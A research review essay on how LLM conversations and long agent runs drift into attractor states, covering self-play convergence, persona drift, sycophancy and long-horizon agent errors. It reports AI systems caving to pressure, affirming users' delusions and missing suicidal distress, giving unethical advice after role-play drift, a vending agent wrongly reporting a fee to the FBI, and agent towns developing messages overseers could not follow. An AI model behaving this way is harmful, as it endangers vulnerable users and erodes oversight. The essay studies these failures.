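Temperature had the largest effect. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but the average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between separate runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. At a temperature of 2, transcripts often consisted of fragments of words, code and several languages. Passages like these probably have similar embeddings, so the small distances don't mean that Phi-4 kept returning to an idea. Conversations generally moved furthest at moderate temperatures.

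Mixing models didn't reliably help either. A group of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 stayed in about as narrow a range as groups of identical copies. The same was true of two "uncensored" models, Cydonia-24B and Noromaid-20B, which hobbyists had fine-tuned for role-play and creative writing with fewer refusals.

Kong and colleagues tested whether the copies converge because they are too agreeable by changing the internal activity of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They found the average difference between its activity for answers that matched a user's views and for answers that didn't, then shifted its activity in the opposite direction as it ran. This reduced its preference for matching answers by 58%. When asked whether 2 + 2 = 4, the altered model began with "No" and then called the statement a mathematical fact. Its conversations still settled as they had before the change.

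They also trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving away from recent messages and from the start of the run. The text moved a long way at first and then turned into nonsense. One run kept repeating "next step" in English and Chinese. The trained model did not move significantly further than the original when distance was measured from the second ten rounds instead of the first. The distance between runs increased, but largely because each run repeated different nonsense.

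Several changes to the set-up also failed, including longer replies, new prompts, personas based on real scholars, larger groups, two other software frameworks and a different way of choosing old messages. Removing GPT-4-mini's long-term memory reduced the movement in meaning. A decoding method that penalised words leading back to recent messages also reduced it, lowering the average distance from 0.144 to 0.110.

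One intervention resembles a disturbance test. Every 30 rounds, the program added unrelated passages to GPT-4-mini's prompts. The conversations briefly left their usual range and then returned. But the program never stored the passages in the copies' memory, so they disappeared while the old conversation remained. The recovery may be due to the program rather than the model, as in Kaplanski's loops with limited memory.

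Kong and colleagues also ran a single model that read only its own output. Its distance from the start again grew quickly at first and then more slowly, so the pattern doesn't require an exchange between copies. This makes explanations based on politeness or conformity between speakers less likely, but the model had been through post-training, which could still be the cause.

With only three runs per model, many of these tests could easily have missed a moderate improvement. They are stronger evidence that none of the 13 changes reliably fixes the problem than that none has any effect.

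### Why an uncensored model is not a base model

Kong and colleagues conclude that sycophancy and safety training don't fully explain the collapse, and they propose that feedback from a model's own output is a more basic cause. Their conclusion is reasonable and carefully worded, but it doesn't extend to preference training as a whole.

The uncensored models are the weakest part of the case. Fine-tuning a model to refuse less doesn't return it to its state before post-training. The model has still learned to take turns and answer in character, and it may keep many of the preferences it learned earlier. Kong and colleagues also compared these models with a pool of other models rather than with the versions the hobbyists started from, so a difference could come from the original model, and a real effect of the fine-tuning could go unnoticed.

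The steering experiment has a similar limit. It reduces agreeableness, but preference training also affects tone, length, caution and the subjects a model tends to raise, and the steering leaves most of those effects in place.

The study doesn't compare conversations from a base model with conversations from its preference-trained version. The five main models are all chat models, and the Llama model is an Instruct version. Kong and colleagues list one model as just "Qwen-7B", which could mean a base or a chat version, but they compare it only with the version they trained for diversity.

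Kong and colleagues' evidence about mechanism is more relevant to base models. They replayed conversations through Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that some induction heads became more active over time. In 759 cases where these heads picked out an earlier sequence, the token that followed it was the model's most likely next token 61% of the time. Base models have induction heads too, so this form of feedback doesn't depend on preference training. But the replay can't show whether post-training makes it stronger or weaker, because they ran it on only one model.

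### Base models in a loop

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* provides the best evidence that base models settle into repetition when they converse. Two base models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, took turns continuing each other's text in 50 conversations, each starting with a sentence from an encyclopedia entry, a news story, a scientific paper, a novel or a chatbot. Within 25 turns per model, 35 of the conversations became repetitive. One began with a sentence about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a long list of errands, with sentences such as "I like to go to the local pharmacy."

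This rules out the strongest form of the claim that preference training creates the end states, since 70% of these conversations settled without it. The temperature was 0.7, so greedy decoding wasn't the cause. The experiment can't show whether chat models would settle more often, because it didn't include any. Its update rule may also have favoured loops, since each model saw only the other's last short output. For example, a model that receives only a list of errands is likely to write more errands.

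These conversations also end differently from those of chat models. The base models repeated sentences and lists, and the examples contain no farewells or talk of cosmic unity. We would expect this if preference training supplies the content, but the openings also differed, since nobody told the base models that they had complete freedom.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) does compare base models with their own Instruct versions, though in rewriting rather than conversation. As in the children's game, each step passed a text to the model with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The next step saw only the result. After 50 steps, the researchers fitted a line relating a property of the final text to the same property of the original:

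$$\text{final} = I + s \cdot \text{initial}$$

If $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at $I/(1-s)$. The researchers call this the attractor's position, and they measure its strength as $1-|s|$. Suppose a text that takes 10 years of schooling to understand ends up at 13, and one that takes 20 ends up at 15. Then $s$ is 0.2 and $I$ is 11, so the attractor is at 13.75 years and has a strength of 0.8. A strength of 1 would mean the final text doesn't depend on the original.

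Training might change where a process settles and how strongly it is drawn there, which correspond roughly to position and strength. In the comparison of base and Instruct versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3 70B, fine-tuning changed both, but not in a consistent direction. The Instruct versions settled on shorter, more difficult texts, while the level of toxicity barely changed. They were drawn more strongly than the base models to a fixed level of toxicity, but less strongly to a fixed level of difficulty.

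The researchers suggest that fine-tuning strengthens attractors where people agree on what they want, as with toxic language, and weakens them where tastes differ. Two pairs of models are too few to establish this. The Instruct models had gone through SFT as well as preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Base models also don't reliably follow instructions to rephrase, which could change their results for reasons unrelated to attractors.

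Judging models on single answers can also hide these effects. In one of the study's tasks, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step but much more toxic text after nine steps. When raters compare single answers in standard preference training, they don't see where the chosen answer would lead after 30 turns, so an end state could be a side effect that no rater approved.

### The missing experiment

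A decisive test would start with one base model and train several versions of it:

1. The base model itself.
2. An SFT version, trained on conversations written by people.
3. The SFT version with further SFT on the preferred answers from a set of comparisons.
4. The SFT version with DPO on the same comparisons.
5. The SFT version with RLHF, using a reward model fitted to the same comparisons.

The version with further SFT is an important control because it learns from the same preferred answers as the DPO version but never sees the rejected ones. If both versions produce the same farewells, the farewells probably came from the example text rather than from preference training. Another DPO version, trained directly from the base model, would show whether preference training can create attractors without SFT first.

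The SFT examples should come from people because many public datasets contain the output of models that already had preference training. For instance, Olmo's Think SFT trained the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1, whose own training included preference reward models. An Olmo checkpoint from before DPO may therefore already show some effects of preference training.

All the versions would need the same loop and the same conversation format, because format can have a large effect. *As a Language Model* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions that invited the models to talk about themselves. The average self-reference score was 0.72 for the base models, 1.27 for the tuned models without their chat template and 1.90 with it. More than half of the total difference therefore came from adding the template. A researcher who ran the chat model with its template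 and the base model without one could easily mistake an effect of format for an effect of training.

A plain transcript with speaker labels would work for every version. The program would stop each reply when the model starts to write the other speaker's label. The researchers could then rerun the trained versions with their chat template to see how the template changes the conversations.

Exact repetition and recurring themes need separate counts because training could affect them differently. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning changes how models process repeated information, so a chat model might avoid repeating sentences but still return to the same subject. In a single count, these effects could cancel out.

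Each version would need far more than five conversations. If the base model settled in 70% of them and the DPO version in 85%, researchers would need about 120 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ideally, they would also train each version more than once, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently.

The experiment could also vary the preferences. One DPO version could learn from raters who like warmth and another from raters who like brevity. If preference training determines the content of the attractors, the first version's conversations should end in something like mutual gratitude and the second's in something much drier, though both might settle equally often. Training versions with different values of $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, would test whether stronger preference training makes settling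 more common.

Researchers could test whether long conversations undo training by comparing how probable each reply is under the base model and under the trained one. If a model is reverting, its replies should increasingly resemble what the base model would have written. They would have to make this comparison before the text starts to repeat, because almost any language model will predict a sentence that has already appeared several times.

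Part of this experiment could start now, because Olmo's base, SFT and DPO checkpoints are public. The versions with further SFT, RLHF and altered preferences would require new training, but a seven-billion-parameter model would be enough for a first test.

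## Do conversations with people drift in the same way?

A person's messages can disrupt a pattern before it settles, but someone who likes the model's tone may answer in the same tone and reinforce it.

One more term in the toy equation for spiritual tone covers both cases. Let $m_n$ be the tone of the model's $n$th reply and $p_n$ the tone of the person's answer to it:

$$m_{n+1} = 0.3\,m_n + 0.6\,p_n + 0.05, \qquad p_n = c\,m_n$$

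The tone levels off at $0.05/(0.7 - 0.6c)$, where $c$ is the share of the model's tone that the person picks up and the other numbers are invented. This gives 0.07 for a person who ignores the model's tone, 0.13 for one who picks up half of it and 0.5 for one who matches it completely. The same model can therefore seem stable with one user and drift a long way with another.

Researchers use "persona drift" to mean a model's gradual move away from the character it was trained or told to have. An attractor is a state the model ends up in, so evidence of drift isn't automatically evidence of an attractor.

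### Forgetting an instruction

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, an early measurement of persona drift, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B Chat talk to each other, with no people involved. The conversations lasted eight rounds, and each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To check whether a copy still followed its prompt at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a test question. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by how likely it was to be French.

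Over 200 conversations, the copies followed their own prompts less and less. They also gradually adopted their partner's instructions, which they could only have picked up from the partner's messages. A model could presumably adopt a person's style in the same way.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model attends less to its prompt as the conversation grows. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. They increased this share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ below 1. For example, $k = 0.5$ turns a share of 4% into 20%. The model then followed its prompt for longer but scored lower on a general knowledge test. This doesn't prove that fading attention caused the drift, because extra attention would probably strengthen an instruction whatever had weakened it.

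### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

Most chat models also have a default character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token.

The researchers asked each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each role with five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model filtered out answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, and did the same with answers given without a role to get a vector for the default Assistant.

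The researchers then looked for the directions in which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Along the other major directions, it was much nearer the middle.

They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average over the $R$ roles that the model fully adopted:

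$$v = \bar{h}_{\mathrm{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto $v$, so a low value means the model is far from its usual character.

When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its real name. Pushing its activations along this direction, away from the Assistant, made it claim to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Their prose resembles the later stages of Claude Opus 4's self-play, but the experiment doesn't show that the Claude copies had moved along a similar axis.

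### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then used three other models to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands to describe its own experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away. The drift therefore depended on the subject. It doesn't meet the second test for an attractor, because coding conversations didn't end up in the same place as philosophical ones.

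The user's latest message alone predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where it was before. The 10% figure adds little support, because a change in position depends on two messages and the prediction used only one. A better test is whether adding the previous position improves the prediction. If the conclusion is right, the model's position mostly follows the user's messages, and an ordinary request should bring the model back.

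In one case study by Lu and colleagues, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, which moved it far from the Assistant, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary questions about investing, it returned to its usual range and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. They call this an "Assistant attractor". I think that goes too far, because the user's questions steered the model back. The return would be evidence of an attractor only if the user hadn't led the model there.

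### What limiting the drift does

Distance from the Assistant made harmful answers more likely, though not inevitable. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second, and the answers to the request were more often harmful if the first reply was far from the Assistant. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far away but the demon gave more harmful answers.

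To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position $\tau$ and corrected the activations $h$ whenever they fell below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 10, a projection of 12 stays the same, while a projection of 4 rises to 10. They applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with $\tau$ near the Assistant's average position.

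They tested this activation capping with prompts that pressed the model into a harmful role. Without capping, 65 to 89% of these prompts succeeded, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If 80% of prompts had succeeded before, about a third of all prompts still would. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so capping might work somewhat less well on new ones.

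Capping also changed longer conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and didn't encourage the delusion. In another replay, Llama recognised signs of suicidal distress that it had missed without capping. These are only a few cases, and a real user might have responded differently to the capped replies.

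### The axis before training

The axis also affects base models. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, both models wrote more about supportive professions such as therapy and consulting, and less about spiritual or religious purposes.

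Post-training therefore seems to build the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the base model already knows. The base model also already knows the spiritual characters at the other end. If long conversations weaken the effect of post-training, some of what a model drifts towards could come from pretraining. But Lu and colleagues didn't measure drift in conversations with base models. They also compared base models only with fully trained versions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

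### Giving in to pressure

A model can keep its usual character and still give in to the user. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers up to seven times. The scripted challenges included "Are you sure?", criticism, and claims that other people disagreed.

On difficult academic questions, criticism reduced Claude's accuracy from 77% after one challenge to 30% after seven. Llama's fell from 29% to 6% after three challenges and to 5% after seven. Most questions had ten options, so random guessing would have been more accurate than Llama was at the end.

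Llama's accuracy had almost stopped changing by the third challenge, but its answers apparently hadn't settled, since on average it changed them after more than a third of the challenges. A researcher who recorded only whether each answer was correct could easily and wrongly conclude that the model had settled on one wrong answer.

A small chance of giving in at each turn also adds up. When Claude's first answer was correct, it changed its answer about 10% of the time at each turn. If that rate stayed constant and every turn were independent, only 48% of correct answers would remain unchanged after seven turns. Telling Llama to be sceptical of the user, or not to agree just because the user said something, didn't help much, and its accuracy after seven rounds of criticism was still around 5%.

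Liu and colleagues attribute the sycophancy partly to RLHF, but they tested no base models. They also didn't compare the challenges with neutral follow-ups, so they can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of conversation length. The challenges all pushed the model to reconsider, much like the repeated "Are you sure?" that He and colleagues used in their two-state chain.

Repeated pressure doesn't always lead to a stable state. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which seven models faced the same false statement repeatedly. They affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of replies, depending on the model, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. Models that switch like this fail even the first test, because they haven't settled.

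### How long do earlier replies matter?

In the 20-turn conversations from *Old Habits Die Hard*, replies tended to repeat the behaviour of the previous reply. Simhi and colleagues describe the models as "geometrically trapped" by their history. Their Markov chain also shows how quickly the effect fades. Suppose two conversations differ only in whether the latest reply was a refusal. If the two probabilities of staying in the same state add up to $S$, the difference in the chance of a refusal $t$ turns later is

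$$(S-1)^t$$

For refusals, $S$ was about 1.58, so the difference is 58 percentage points after one turn, 20 after three and 7 after five. For the average $S$ of 1.31, it is only 3 points after three turns. The real influence probably lasts longer, because turns before the last one also matter directly. Still, a state that conversations usually leave within a few turns is only a weak attractor.

For the geometric analysis, Simhi and colleagues compared the model's average activations for replies with and without each behaviour and measured the angle between them. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors. Behaviours with larger angles tended to be more persistent, with a correlation of 0.78 across three models and six datasets. But the results cluster by behaviour, so much of that correlation could come from refusal having both the highest persistence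 and the largest angles.

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that each was unrelated to the last, the angles stayed similar but the behaviour carried over much less. The earlier text was still there, which suggests that history influences a reply mainly when the next message continues the same subject.

People who are deeply involved in a conversation often stay on one subject for a long time. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. Many of these people believed that the chatbot was sentient, or developed pseudoscientific theories with mystical themes. A language model labelled 15% of the people's messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

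Mehta and colleagues fitted a model in which each endorsement makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades at every turn. They estimated the effect of the person and the chatbot on each other and on themselves. The following figures, calculated from their estimates, show how much one endorsement adds to the log-odds that the chatbot endorses a delusion later. (An increase of 0.69 doubles the odds.)

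| Chatbot turns later | Effect of the person's message | Effect of the chatbot's own message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.68 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 5 | Less than 0.01 | 0.32 |

The person can quickly push the chatbot towards a delusion, but the chatbot's own replies keep it there for longer. Successive endorsements also add up when they come close together. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages added 1.09 to the log-odds, roughly tripling the odds.

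The chatbots also appeared to influence the people, since a version of the model without that influence fitted the data much worse. However, the method shows only that one kind of message helps to predict another. If a conversation stays on a delusional subject for an hour, the chatbot's messages will predict each other even if none of them causes the next. Most of the people in the sample also came from a support group for users who felt chatbots had harmed them, so the results don't show how often ordinary conversations develop this way.

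Experiments with simulated users avoid the ethical problem of encouraging delusions in real people, but they may not reproduce how people and models influence each other. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real people and models each became more sycophantic in response to the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at the next turn. Simulations could therefore underestimate how far conversations with people escalate.

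### Corrections that wear off

The closest thing to a disturbance test is a small study, *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 12 November 2026). Simulated users made delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen. Partway through, Luthra tried to correct the models, for example by telling them at turn 4 to be honest or by asking them to assess their own behaviour. The models then explicitly criticised the claims, but went back to affirming them within a few turns once the user resumed the original line of conversation.

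When Luthra took the claims that a model had affirmed and presented them in isolation, the model criticised them correctly. Removing the emotional content had no clear effect, and neither did telling the model that the user held a senior position. But Luthra ran most of the interventions only on Haiku 5.5, and both of these null results come from small samples with one model.

Luthra suggests that the model's earlier validating replies outweigh a brief correction, but hasn't tested this. The user's return to the original line explains the model's behaviour equally well. Mehta and colleagues estimate that one new delusional message has a much larger immediate effect than an earlier reply from the chatbot. A model that only followed the latest message would also criticise the claims when told to and affirm them again when the user did. Returning under renewed pressure therefore doesn't pass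 the third test.

Luthra's hypothesis would be easy to test by rewriting the model's earlier replies so that they question the claims, while leaving every user message unchanged. If the model still goes back to affirming the claims, its earlier replies aren't the cause. A second test could keep the validating replies but have the user ask a neutral question about the same subject. If the model then affirms the delusion without prompting, renewed pressure from the user can't explain it.

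Correcting the model at every turn seems to work better. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that long conversations could increase delusion-related language, but that giving the model an updated score for such language at each turn reduced or reversed the increase. This fits either explanation, since a repeated reminder can counter both the old text and the user's latest message.

### Person, text or training?

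The best evidence that accumulated text affects a model's replies comes from varying that text while keeping the latest message the same. *DelusionEval* (Moore, 2026) gave models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the failure rate to 41.1%.

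The earlier replies came from the chatbot each person had originally used, so a model can be affected by a history that another model wrote, and copying its own habits can't be the whole explanation. But the added messages also included much more text from the person, including context that could make the delusion seem more plausible, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the person's text from those of the chatbot's.

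Training affects the direction of drift. 404 Media describes a study of chatbots in which Grok and Gemini performed worst with a user who showed signs of delusion, while the newest GPT model and Claude were the safest and became more cautious as the conversations went on. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also found that models followed different paths. Claude Haiku 4.5 quickly began to treat ambiguous early experiences as clinical symptoms, and recommended that the user disengage before the two had much chance to examine the beliefs together.

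The role of preference training is less clear. A model may affirm a delusion because raters rewarded agreement during training, or because it has drifted away from the Assistant character it was trained to have. The capping experiments support the second explanation for at least some conversations with Qwen, because keeping the model near that character made it less willing to affirm the delusion. The answers that changed under "Are you sure?" fit the first explanation better, since a model can give in politely while still acting as a helpful assistant.

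None of these studies compared how far a model drifts before and after preference training, so the fourth test remains open. Researchers could replay the same conversations, with the same earlier replies, through the SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model. If the DPO checkpoint affirmed more of the user's claims, preference training would be responsible for at least part of the effect. Replaying the conversations with each checkpoint's own replies would show whether the difference grows over the conversation.

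## What does this mean for agents on long tasks?

An agent that works on a task for hours also reads its own earlier output, including its mistakes. If it tends to continue the patterns it finds there, one wrong step can affect many later ones. But long tasks can also fail for a simpler reason unrelated to that history.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing 100 steps is then $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task can be if the agent is to complete it with probability $s$, given an accuracy of $p$ per step:

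$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 steps | 13% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |

Raising an agent's success rate on single steps from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets it complete tasks ten times as long.

Real steps aren't independent. An agent that notices and fixes its errors does better than the formula predicts, and one whose errors lead to further errors does worse. Suppose an agent makes an error 1% of the time after a correct step but 90% of the time after a wrong one. The chance of 100 flawless steps is still 37%, because the higher error rate applies only after a first error. But the average number of wrong steps rises from 1 to about 8, in runs averaging ten. The extra errors make no difference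 if one error ruins the task, but they matter a lot if the agent could otherwise have recovered.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They tested it on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using a task that requires no planning. Each model received a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

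All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 95% per step. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when they did each separately, so they struggled mainly to keep track of the total.

To test whether earlier mistakes affected later accuracy, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inserted error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

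Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Even when every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 correct turns, but they too became less accurate when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the ability that lets models learn from examples in the prompt can also lead them to continue a pattern of wrong answers.

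Self-conditioning explains why the models' accuracy keeps falling after the first error. It can't explain why half the runs had failed by turn 15, because every run has an error-free history until its first error.

Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3. With thinking mode on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the model to get the task right rather than to continue the text, or that the model may start afresh each turn because the program deletes its earlier reasoning. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their previous answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

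This is compatible with the finding that reasoning models are especially prone to loops, because those loops develop within one long piece of reasoning, while this task needs only a short calculation at each turn. The experiment didn't compare base models with their preference-trained versions, so it doesn't show what preference training does.

The newest models in the study date from 2025, but GPT-5 could already add 2,176 numbers in a single turn and get the total right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 numbers for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps. The strongest models of late 2026 also reason before they answer, so I expect them to show little self-conditioning on a task this simple.

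Real tasks are harder to judge. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that failures resembling self-conditioning made up 20% of the total on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But the researchers searched for categories such as "inefficient plan", so some of these failures may have come from poor planning instead.

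### Wrong turns in a conversation

An agent can also go wrong by answering before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so a model that answers at this point gets three hours. The user then mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the correct answer five hours.

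Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instructions removed little information, since models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance.

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to separate a model's ability from its reliability. Near-best performance (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between near-best and near-worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. The models could therefore often solve the problem, but whether they did depended on small differences early in the conversation. A gap of around 30 points remained even with the temperature set to zero for both the model and the simulated user.

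The study found that models answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too much on their previous attempts. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

A follow-up with two models gives the clearest evidence that the earlier attempts do harm. After the conversation, the user restated every fact in one message and the model answered again. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it received the same facts in a new conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% and 84.4%, respectively. Each model had all the information both times, so the earlier conversation itself lowered scores by 14 to 18 points.

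These models are all from spring 2025 or earlier, and the figures shouldn't be applied to current agents. But the strongest models in the study lost about as much of their performance as the weakest, so better single answers alone might not solve the problem.

Repeated runs of the same conversation ended very differently, whereas an attractor should make different runs end similarly, so this isn't good evidence for an attractor. It looks more like a process with several possible endings, some of which an early guess makes hard to leave.

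### Vending machines and Pokémon

Two reports from 2025 describe agents that got stuck for much longer. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that derailed. In one, Claude wrongly assumed that its orders had arrived, eventually decided to close the business, and then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Agents rarely recovered from such episodes.

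The failures didn't clearly correlate with when the context window filled up, so running out of memory probably wasn't the main cause. But the benchmark doesn't show that the derailed runs had entered attractor states. They derailed in different ways, and nobody tested whether an agent would return to the same fixation after an interruption.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes an agent that played Pokémon Blue. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. False beliefs about the game could also get into its list of goals and its summaries, and sometimes took a very long time to correct. The agent still finished the game, taking about 800 hours in its first full run.

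By 2026, agents were running for weeks in much more complicated simulations. Emergence, a company that develops AI agents, built a platform for studying them in simulated towns. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that tests lasting minutes or hours miss changes in behaviour that only appear over weeks or months. According to Fortune (2026), among the first towns, the one run by Claude remained largely stable and had no crime, while the one run by Grok recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. Each model ran only one town, so it is unclear how typical either outcome was.

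### Why agents now finish long tasks

By late 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The largest example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Agents could not do this if long interactions always ended in loops.

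A computer could check the proof, unlike a self-play conversation. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. It then completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. If a check catches every error and the agent gets one retry at each failed step, the success rate rises to 99%. Self-conditioning reduces this benefit. If the agent repeats its mistake on half of its retries, the success rate is only 61%.

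A check also makes large numbers of agents more useful. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, at least one of 10,000 independent attempts almost certainly will, and the check can pick it out. Agents that share results or make the same mistakes aren't independent, so this calculation is only illustrative. Training that narrows a model's answers can reduce the benefit, because a thousand attempts at the same idea are worth little more than one.

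Outside feedback and fresh contexts also help. When a test fails, a programming agent gets information that it didn't write itself, and a new agent can start on a problem without reading the last one's failed attempts. Two copies of a model exchanging goodbyes have neither, and no goal that would make another goodbye a mistake.

But feedback has to concern the behaviour it is meant to keep stable. Emergence gave its towns real weather and news, and the agents' way of speaking still changed.

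### Agent groups that develop a dialect

In September 2026, Emergence reported on a second set of eight towns, with ten agents in each. Seven towns each used one model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth used a mix of them. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the towns ran for 16 days and made more than 850,000 model calls. The agents had jobs, money and reputation scores.

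They also developed expressions that nobody had given them. Agents based on OpenAI's models used "clean null" for a confirmed absence of a signal. In the town run by Mistral's model, the phrase "the ledger remembers", meaning that past actions are on record and will count, appeared more than 5,000 times. One Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A "cold read" is a check by someone with no stake in the result, and the document had survived three such reviews.

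Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that up to half of the agents' messages became unintelligible to people. According to SmarterArticles, in the first days reviewers couldn't follow roughly 55% of messages from Gemini agents, 50% from OpenAI's, over 40% from Claude's and 20% from DeepSeek's, while those from Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly clear. The Mistral agents used their favourite phrase thousands of times, so repeating a phrase isn't the same as becoming unintelligible.

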